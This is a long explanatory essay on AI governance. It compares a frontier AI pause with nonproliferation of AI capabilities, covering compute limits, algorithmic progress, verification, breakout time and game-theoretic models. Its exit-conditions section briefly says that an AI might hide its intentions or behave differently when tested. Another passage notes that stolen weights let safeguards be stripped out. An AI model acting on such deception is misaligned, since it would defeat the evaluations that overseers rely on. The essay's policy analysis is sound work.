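# Enforcing a pause on frontier AI compared with preventing the spread of AI capabilities

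## What a pause and a nonproliferation regime each restrict

Governments can limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by restricting its creation or its spread. A frontier pause forbids covered developers from building AI systems beyond a stated capability or computing limit, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Capability nonproliferation means preventing others from acquiring a dangerous AI capability that some actors already have or soon will. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced systems at a given date; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI.

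A pause and a nonproliferation regime differ in who may have a dangerous system. For example, a pause would prohibit everyone, including the most advanced company, from creating an AI that could guide an amateur through engineering a virus. A nonproliferation regime would allow that company to create the system, keep it and perhaps sell supervised access to it, but would prohibit other actors from obtaining it.

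*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines a pause under which developers stop frontier research but can keep serving their existing models to customers. Nonproliferation denies AI to outsiders but leaves the leading developers free to keep advancing, so it does little to reduce the danger that one of them loses control of its own system.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt AI development worldwide before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation programme modelled on the controls that states apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

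### The inputs that both regimes act on

Compute is the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. The total work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. For a training run, the total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the running time in seconds. A developer with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total by running them ten times as long, so a limit on training compute is different from a limit on facility size.

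Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These peak rates come from manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can differ.

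In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world sales of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

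Chips are an attractive target for regulation because they are physical objects made in few factories. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, count only dozens of highly advanced chip plants. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training compute and benchmark performance correlate at over 95%, and infer that chip controls substantially limit what an actor denied chips can do. But the correlation is based on existing models and does not establish how much compute a particular capability will need in later years.

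Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, a developer under a constant compute limit could match what would have taken eight times the limit at the start. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute will not by itself pause AI development, even a cap below current practice, because training data and algorithms will keep improving.

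Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever has a copy can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and some of these models already have capabilities that a nonproliferation regime might aim to contain. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one and doesn't require a copy of the stronger model's weights.

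Skilled staff are the remaining input. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that few human experts can push the frontier now, which makes research more practical to oversee. It adds that AI systems will probably automate much of this work. If they do, tracking people will reveal less about where research is happening.

Barnett and colleagues list technical measures for each of these inputs, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe many of the same measures for a different purpose. The table compares typical uses.

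| Input | Under a frontier pause | Under capability nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A cap on compute for training, or a stop to new chip production | Export licences and checks on resale |
| Data centres | Checks on what the chips are computing | Checks that the chips remain with their declared owner |
| Weights | Limits on further training, and security against theft | Security against theft, and no public release of dangerous models |
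| Algorithms | A ban on some lines of research | Secrecy about methods |
| Skilled staff | Monitoring for work on secret projects | Vetting, and programmes against insider threats |

### Forms of a pause

A voluntary pause needs only promises from companies. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate held the same year, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend that proposal. Most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance in one jump when it ended.

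The debaters preferred other kinds of pause. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less time than the leader was ahead of its rivals, so a leader two years ahead would pause for just under two years. A "regulatory" pause would last until an agency was ready to examine new models. Advocates of a total stop doubted that any agency could test them safely.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the voluntary moratorium because they think militaries want the very capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification or the threat of force, they argue, each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. This is a strong objection to a pause that rests on trust, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspections. Their own strategy includes inspections and joint off-switches among its measures for stabilising relations between rival states.

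National rules can impose something milder than a pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress in September 2026. Under "pacing", as Amodei (2026) defines it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, companies continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation with speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. That wait would briefly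 pause one use of a model without limiting how capable models eventually become.

The accord that the White House and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is even further from a pause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These govern how a company works but do not limit what it may build.

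International proposals are the most restrictive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines chip controls with restrictions on research, and would stay in force until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous. A moratorium on chip production, one of the plans Barnett and colleagues assess, would act earlier in the supply chain. Rival states could check fairly easily that advanced chip plants had stopped producing, without examining how existing chips were being used.

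Each of these pauses also needs a limit and an end. An end date is easy to verify, but Finke observes that developers who expect the pause to lapse could spend it preparing to accelerate. A compute limit can be measured before training starts, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A capability limit is more closely tied to the danger, but developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Barnett and colleagues rate compute thresholds as ready to implement and capability thresholds as still needing significant effort.

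### Forms of nonproliferation

How nonproliferation works depends mainly on whom it is meant to exclude. A rival state has intelligence services, money and often its own chip industry. The main tools against it are export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and security strong enough to resist professional espionage. Criminals and terrorists are more likely to download a model, buy access under a false name or receive a file from a sympathetic insider, so screening customers and restricting open release matter more against them.

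In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation programme at terrorist groups and small "pariah" states. They consider it implausible to secure AI companies against a superpower's spies, because the attempt could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on, many of whom are Chinese nationals. For rival powers, they propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage against any project that seeks dominance. This makes China a prospective partner in nonproliferation, with its own reasons to keep chips from terrorists. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety, which makes China both a target of the restrictions and a partner. *Superintelligence Strategy* also blurs the distinction between partner and target, since its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that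 reroutes chips to China.

Compute security, one of the programme's three parts, means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from unauthorised owners. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Officials would compare those records with what they find on site, cameras with tamper-evident seals would monitor declared chips, and inspectors would confirm that owners had scrapped chips reported as obsolete. Changes to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could also make a chip estimate its location to within tens to hundreds of kilometres from signal delays, stop working unless an authority periodically renewed its permission, or connect only to approved chips.

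Hendrycks and colleagues say these functions can be achieved without redesigning the hardware. Barnett and colleagues are less optimistic. They rate shipment tracking as ready for use but put hardware-based location tracking in their lowest readiness category. An early regime would therefore have to depend mostly on paperwork and inspectors.

Information security protects weights and research ideas. The proposed measures include limiting access to staff who need it, vetting employees, sharing government intelligence about hackers and testing companies' defences with simulated attacks. The programme would also include an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such weights, once public, are "irreversibly proliferated".

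AI security, the third part, consists of safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and install mechanisms that interrupt it when its internal processing relates to weapons. Know-your-customer checks let verified users, such as virologists, access capabilities that are blocked for anonymous users. Governments would test the safeguards, and liability for misuse would give developers a reason to keep improving them.

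These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, because a thief who has the weights can strip them out. If information security fails, AI security fails too, and compute becomes the main remaining obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend layers of imperfect defences and describe nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution". Its benefit is an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when governments can stockpile protective equipment and strengthen critical infrastructure.

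### Detecting a violation and reversing it

Verification means checking whether another party is keeping to the rules, and enforcement means preventing violations or responding to them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat enforcement as a separate subject and assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on evading checks. Verification matters because a state that limits its AI while others do not could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI at all if they cannot confirm that others comply.

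Scher and colleagues would first respond to a detected violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Finke describes a stronger arrangement from the literature, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. However, Finke assumes for planning purposes that no such system exists.

A breakout is a violation in which an actor moves from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, and the breakout time is how long that takes. The response window is the time a complying party has to detect and respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive. If inspectors find an illegal training run halfway through, the authorities can still shut down the chips before the model is finished. They have no comparable way to intervene when inspectors find a published weight file, because copies remain in circulation.

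How much a violation can be undone depends largely on which input has escaped control, and only partly on which regime was violated. Officials can seize smuggled chips, so some nonproliferation failures are partly reversible. A model built in breach of a pause can leak like any other, and researchers cannot unlearn a method. Every enforcement measure also stops working below some facility size or compute level.

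### Four questions, and a shared foundation

Four questions bear on which regime is easier to enforce:

- What must inspectors monitor, and how intrusively?
- How long must the restraint last?
- How many companies and states must comply?
- How visible is a violation, and does it become visible while others can still respond?

What a policy restricts depends partly on its target. A frontier target moves up with the most advanced systems, while a fixed-capability target stays at one level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach each year.

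The two regimes also rely on some of the same controls. All five plans that Barnett and colleagues compare, from a moratorium on chip production to *Superintelligence Strategy*, require substantial control over compute through chip tracking, monitoring of data centres or limits on manufacturing. Most also require secure weights and restrictions on open release. Governments can therefore combine a pause with nonproliferation, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose members halt their own frontier development and rely on nonproliferation and enforcement against actors who might continue elsewhere. A chip register built for export control would supply part of what a pause needs, but inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were computing.

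## The argument that nonproliferation never ends and a pause can

One argument for a pause over nonproliferation is that a government could eventually stop enforcing a pause but would have to enforce nonproliferation indefinitely.

According to this argument, an AI that can help a novice engineer a virus remains dangerous however advanced other systems become. The cost of building such an AI falls every year, so more people can afford it, and officials have to monitor more and smaller facilities. Some people will always want to cause mass harm, so the monitoring can never safely stop. A pause, by contrast, gives researchers time to learn to build more capable AI safely, which is a task they can finish. Governments can lift the pause once the researchers succeed.

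### Why a fixed capability becomes harder to contain

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, bases the first half of this argument on the difference between frontier and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target, such as tracking how close companies are to human-level AI, can concentrate on the largest and most expensive projects. Stopping novices from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target, so the government has to watch everyone who can reach that level of ability, and that group keeps growing.

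Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a small nuclear bomb takes less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, officials could control large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

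The cost of building a language model with a given level of capability has already fallen. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite a count of 29 organisations that had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. They conclude that if governments tried to control a fixed level of capability, the controls would reach ever smaller actors and might one day cover individual citizens.

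Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that any nonproliferation regime for AI would face "constant erosion". To maintain it, governments would need to license new models and restrict both open-weight releases and online access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters would also accept limits on researchers moving between countries, and expect the demands to keep escalating unless supporters say where they would stop. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but states did not have to rebuild it every few years.

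Kapoor and Narayanan explain the contrast by saying that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. This overstates the difference, since advanced chips are such a bottleneck. Toner's comparison is more accurate because achieving a given capability takes fewer chips each year.

The argument also applies to only some kinds of nonproliferation. A government may want to keep a rival state two years behind the leading companies, whatever those companies can do at the time. The computing clusters that matter for this goal are getting larger. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many actors can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a policy could last indefinitely without having to restrict ever smaller actors. The claim that nonproliferation grows steadily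 more intrusive therefore applies mainly to efforts to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists.

### How quickly the cost falls

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes N₀ chips today, and that the compute it needs falls r-fold each year. After t years, the same training takes N₀/rᵗ chips. The time until it fits into a smaller facility with N₁ chips is therefore:

t = ln(N₀/N₁) / ln(r)

If a model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and r is 3, a 10,000-chip facility could train it after 2.1 years, a 1,000-chip facility after 4.2 years and a 100-chip facility after 6.3 years. Secret data centres become hard to detect at about 10,000 chips. Tripling the length of the training run would cut the number of chips needed to a third and bring each of these dates forward by a year.

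The value of r is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2× to 6× a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) reviews the published estimates and guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often do not disclose their training compute, and models soon score too highly on most benchmarks for researchers to use those benchmarks to track long-term trends.

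*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses the benchmark problem by putting many tests on a single scale. Its main method gives 6× a year, and a direct comparison of models gives about 10×. Scher (2025) reports faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each level of capability, Scher measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach it fell. The weighted average was 60× a year and the median 16×, and Scher's overall expectation is 20×. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thought this was an overestimate, but agreed that 3× was too low for developers catching up with existing models.

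The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, at about 2.5× a year with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. It pools four measurements. The main one is the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so it is a better guide to the compute needed to use a capability than to the compute needed to train a model that has it.

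| Fall in compute per year | Basis | Years until 10,000 chips suffice | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3× | Worked example | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10× | Ho | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20× | Scher | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Across Ho's 80% interval, the time for the 1,000-chip facility ranges from 1.2 to 6.6 years. Cheaper hardware shortens it further for anyone limited by money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this would cut the dollar cost of a fixed capability about 4.5-fold a year. A thousandfold reduction would then take 4.6 years, instead of 6.3 with algorithmic gains alone.

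But the formula may overstate the threat from very small facilities, because it applies the same r at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3×10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from this work that efficiency at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP doubles about every 13 months, compared with 8 months in an earlier estimate. At that rate, each tenfold reduction in chips would take 3.6 years. The experiments used tiny models, though, and nobody has shown that the same relationship holds for the largest training runs, which now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

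### When nonproliferation can end

The harm that malicious people can do with a given AI depends on the defences they face, even though such people may always exist. Toner therefore proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widely available, to prepare for its spread. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to adapting to climate change as well as reducing emissions. Societies can make a harmful use of AI harder to attempt, block the attempt, or limit the damage afterwards.

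Nonproliferation can support this strategy by lengthening the buffer. If defenders need three years to prepare for a capability that would otherwise spread in one, the controls have to add two years. Toner supports limited measures of this kind, such as keeping new models private for a time, along with better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming.

Many supporters of nonproliferation may want only a temporary delay. Toner reports that some of them, when pressed, say they mean delaying open releases by a year or two. Toner reads *Superintelligence Strategy* as a call to prevent the spread indefinitely, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote it, do not present their programme as permanent. The disagreement is partly about how long controls can delay the spread, which Kapoor and Narayanan put at a few months.

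A case from 2026 shows how short the buffer can be. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic decided in April not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could prepare before similar capabilities spread. Less than three months later, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of AI-driven attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe governments can restrict such capabilities to benign actors. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies have much weaker defences than technology companies.

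Temporary controls can also become permanent in practice. Under nonproliferation, the leading developers keep advancing and each dangerous new capability starts another buffer, so officials might drop the controls on one capability only to need them for the next. Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made widely available models much better at hacking. A pause would slow the arrival of new threats, which is an advantage even when the goal is to prevent misuse.

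### Exit conditions for a pause

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of the work, so limited or temporary restraint could still make a significant difference. This supports a pause with a fixed end date, but the research may not be complete by then. Governments can avoid that problem by ending the pause only when a condition is met, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but developers may never meet it.

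In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers might be unable for decades or even centuries to prove that a new system is safe. Other groups could also come to support the pause for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs. Barnett estimates a chance of between 10% and 50% that restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

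Some past moratoriums have been lifted, while others led to permanent restrictions. Barnett notes that the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, ended fairly quickly. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a permanent treaty in 1963, and Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months, became part of a programme to close every plant. Barnett's list is too short and varied to show how often a temporary ban becomes permanent.

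Barnett's objection is most convincing if governments demand strict proof of safety, but they could ask for less. Carlsmith suggests requiring AI companies to present safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, certified by a neutral third party. Regulators approve reactors and aircraft without proof that they can never fail, so a similar standard could serve as the condition for ending a pause. It would still be harder to apply to AI, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident records and because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it is being tested.

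Even successful safety research might not allow governments to lift every restriction. If researchers learned to build a superhuman AI that reliably follows its operators' instructions, a terrorist could still misuse it, and a careless developer could build a similar system without the safety measures. Unless defences had also improved, governments would have to follow the pause with nonproliferation. The work done during a pause is therefore finite only if completing it protects people from developers who ignore the results.

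A fixed end date can also weaken compliance with the pause. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* points out that players in a repeated game often cooperate because they value future cooperation more than the gain from cheating now. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has this reason to cooperate then. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

This reasoning assumes that each country would prefer to cheat if there were no future rounds, and Carlsmith doubts that assumption. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to do the same. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Both countries might then comply even with a known end date.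 Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush regardless.

### How a long pause becomes a fixed-capability target

A pause turns the forbidden next model into a fixed capability. At the start, the pause appears to have a frontier target, because it concerns only the most advanced systems. Frontier targets stay manageable because the bar rises with progress, but a pause holds the bar in place. If training the forbidden model would take 100,000 chips when the pause begins, and r remains at 3, a secret 10,000-chip facility could train it 2.1 years later, just as under nonproliferation.

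*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a treaty that limits training compute. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor smaller clusters. Controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore expects governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

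Matthew Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. One reason is that even a ban that raised the price of hardware elevenfold might delay developers by only about a decade if hardware kept improving. The delay would be six years at the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Hardware would probably improve more slowly if the ban also halted production of advanced chips, but algorithms could continue to advance.

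*AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, describes a pause that adjusts to falling costs. Its limit would depend on how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to a dangerous one. The proposed minimum is two to three years, so that the real figure is likely to be at least one year even if the estimate is wrong. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the supervising authority could lower the limit, order companies to destroy the weights of their best models, and reduce the number of chips any organisation may hold.

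This design would make a pause much more demanding than a freeze at the current level. The pause would probably begin with destroying existing models, including GPT-6. It also cannot start from a capability level below that of the best open-weight models.

### What a pause can still prevent

A pause that begins early enough keeps one important advantage, because nobody has the forbidden model. Peter Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. If the training requirement fell by a factor of three each year (r = 3), it would take 8.4 years to drop from 100,000 chips to 10. Someone who stole the weights could run the model immediately.

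Destroying a dangerous model after training would not restore this advantage. Developers store many copies across different chips and save more during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even if a company deleted every copy, it might not be able to prove it to a rival state. Peter Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This is a serious difficulty for *AI breakout time*, which relies on deletion whenever the limit falls.

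A pause also denies other developers a model to learn from. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps developers reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it does not let them go beyond the most capable model available. The compute needed to train a forbidden model may therefore fall more slowly than the compute needed to match a model that some company already runs, so estimates of catch-up progress such as Scher's are more relevant to nonproliferation than to a pause. The difference may be modest, though. Ho notes that some studies find very rapid progress even when they try to exclude distilled models.

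Limits on research could slow the decline further. If they reduced r from 3 to 1.5, 1,000 chips would suffice after 11.4 years instead of 4.2. A limit on compute might achieve part of this without controlling ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it accounts for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. It suggests that much of the measured progress may come from the growth of computing budgets, about fourfold a year. If so, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing.

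A compute limit may not stop AI progress, because companies could still improve their data. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Matthew Barnett adds that researchers can make algorithmic progress through small experiments and publish the results online, so a ban would require police to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. Peter Barnett is somewhat more hopeful about limiting research, at least until AI can do the research.

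Nonproliferation leaves the leading developers free to use AI for AI research, which could make the cost fall faster than it ever has. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research became self-accelerating without additional chips or human researchers, although Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. New methods would also help other actors if the methods leaked or several companies discovered them independently. A pause could prevent some of this acceleration, provided it also restricts the use of existing models for AI research.

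### The jump when a pause expires

A pause that stops training but not chip production creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that developers could exploit as soon as the pause ends. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer returned to that trend in one step after a two-year pause, its next training run would use 25 times as much compute as its last. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient each year, the combined effect would be equivalent to a 225-fold increase in compute.

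The new model would probably be no more capable than one the developer would have built by then without a pause. But researchers would lose the intermediate models, on which they could have tested their safety methods. Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because a society might have to absorb several years of progress at once. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on whether two years of research on existing models is worth more than the chance to study each new generation as it appears.

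Governments can reduce the jump at the end of a pause by limiting how many chips accumulate. If they allow construction to continue, the stock could grow quickly. *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A larger stock also makes cheating faster during the pause, so limiting production would make the pause easier to enforce as well as to exit.

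Governments could also lift the pause gradually. A compute limit that doubled every three months would spread a 25-fold increase over about fourteen months and allow evaluators to test several intermediate models. Inspections would have to continue throughout, and governments would need to agree on each step while companies had a growing incentive to move early. Matthew Barnett fears that the prospect of a jump would make governments reluctant to end the pause. Since the overhang grows with time, each extension would strengthen the case for the next.

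Nonproliferation can also end abruptly, although the sudden change is in how many people have a capability. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat a regime that relies on restricting access, and that the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

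## Formal models of how long each restraint can hold

Two mathematical models from 2026 examine how long governments could sustain a pause or benefit from withholding a dangerous AI model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out when two rival countries would keep to a mutual pause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out when keeping a model from the public gives defenders a useful head start. Most inputs in both papers are illustrative, so the dates and percentages below show how the mechanisms work and are not forecasts.

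### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. It begins when the leader reaches the "Automated Coder", the stage at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. It ends with an AI that beats the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from the first stage to the second.

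Several of these inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distilling American models, and a halt would leave China with no new ones to copy.

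Gan calls this copying diffusion. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower advances at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, and the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months, where G₀ is the gap at the time of the halt. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the formula implies that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first. The follower then closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31%. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

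A leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations, a pause of that length with continued safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause can last longer, and in the simulations it lowers the probability to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36.

These reductions depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that every month of safety research cuts the later danger by a constant proportion, so research never gets stuck. The other is that the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival, for example through a defensive intervention. If instead each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

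The leader could also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, but the timing matters. The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best form of domestic regulation, partly because it would slow companies most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous. However, in Gan's simulations with a racing follower, a monthly risk ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the late slowdown lets the follower catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

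### Why the response window shrinks

A mutual pause gives each country a chance to cheat. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader stays paused until it finds out and restarts its own programme. The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the cheating and restart before the follower catches up. Gan therefore defines the follower's response window as the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time.

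While both countries comply, neither advances, so the capability gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins one year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that begins on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the time the programme needs to catch up falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61. If it begins two years into the pause, it needs 5.74 months.

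A monitoring system that is fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. Suppose inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme. If the programme began on the first day, they would find it two months before the follower overtook the leader. If it began a year later, they would find it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

The growing stock of chips also causes the jump at the end of a pause. In Gan's model, a leader that waits 36 months finishes at month 39.6, doing in 3.6 months the work that would have taken 18 without the pause. The 36-month pause therefore delays the final system by only 21.6 months. Gan's earlier *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) showed the same effect for a single company.

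### When both countries prefer to comply

The shrinking window ends the agreement only when monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. To find that point, Gan assigns each government a value for four outcomes. In the baseline example, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The values are the same for both countries:

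- Cooperation: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- A successful breakout: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- A race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival breaks out: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both then race and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5.

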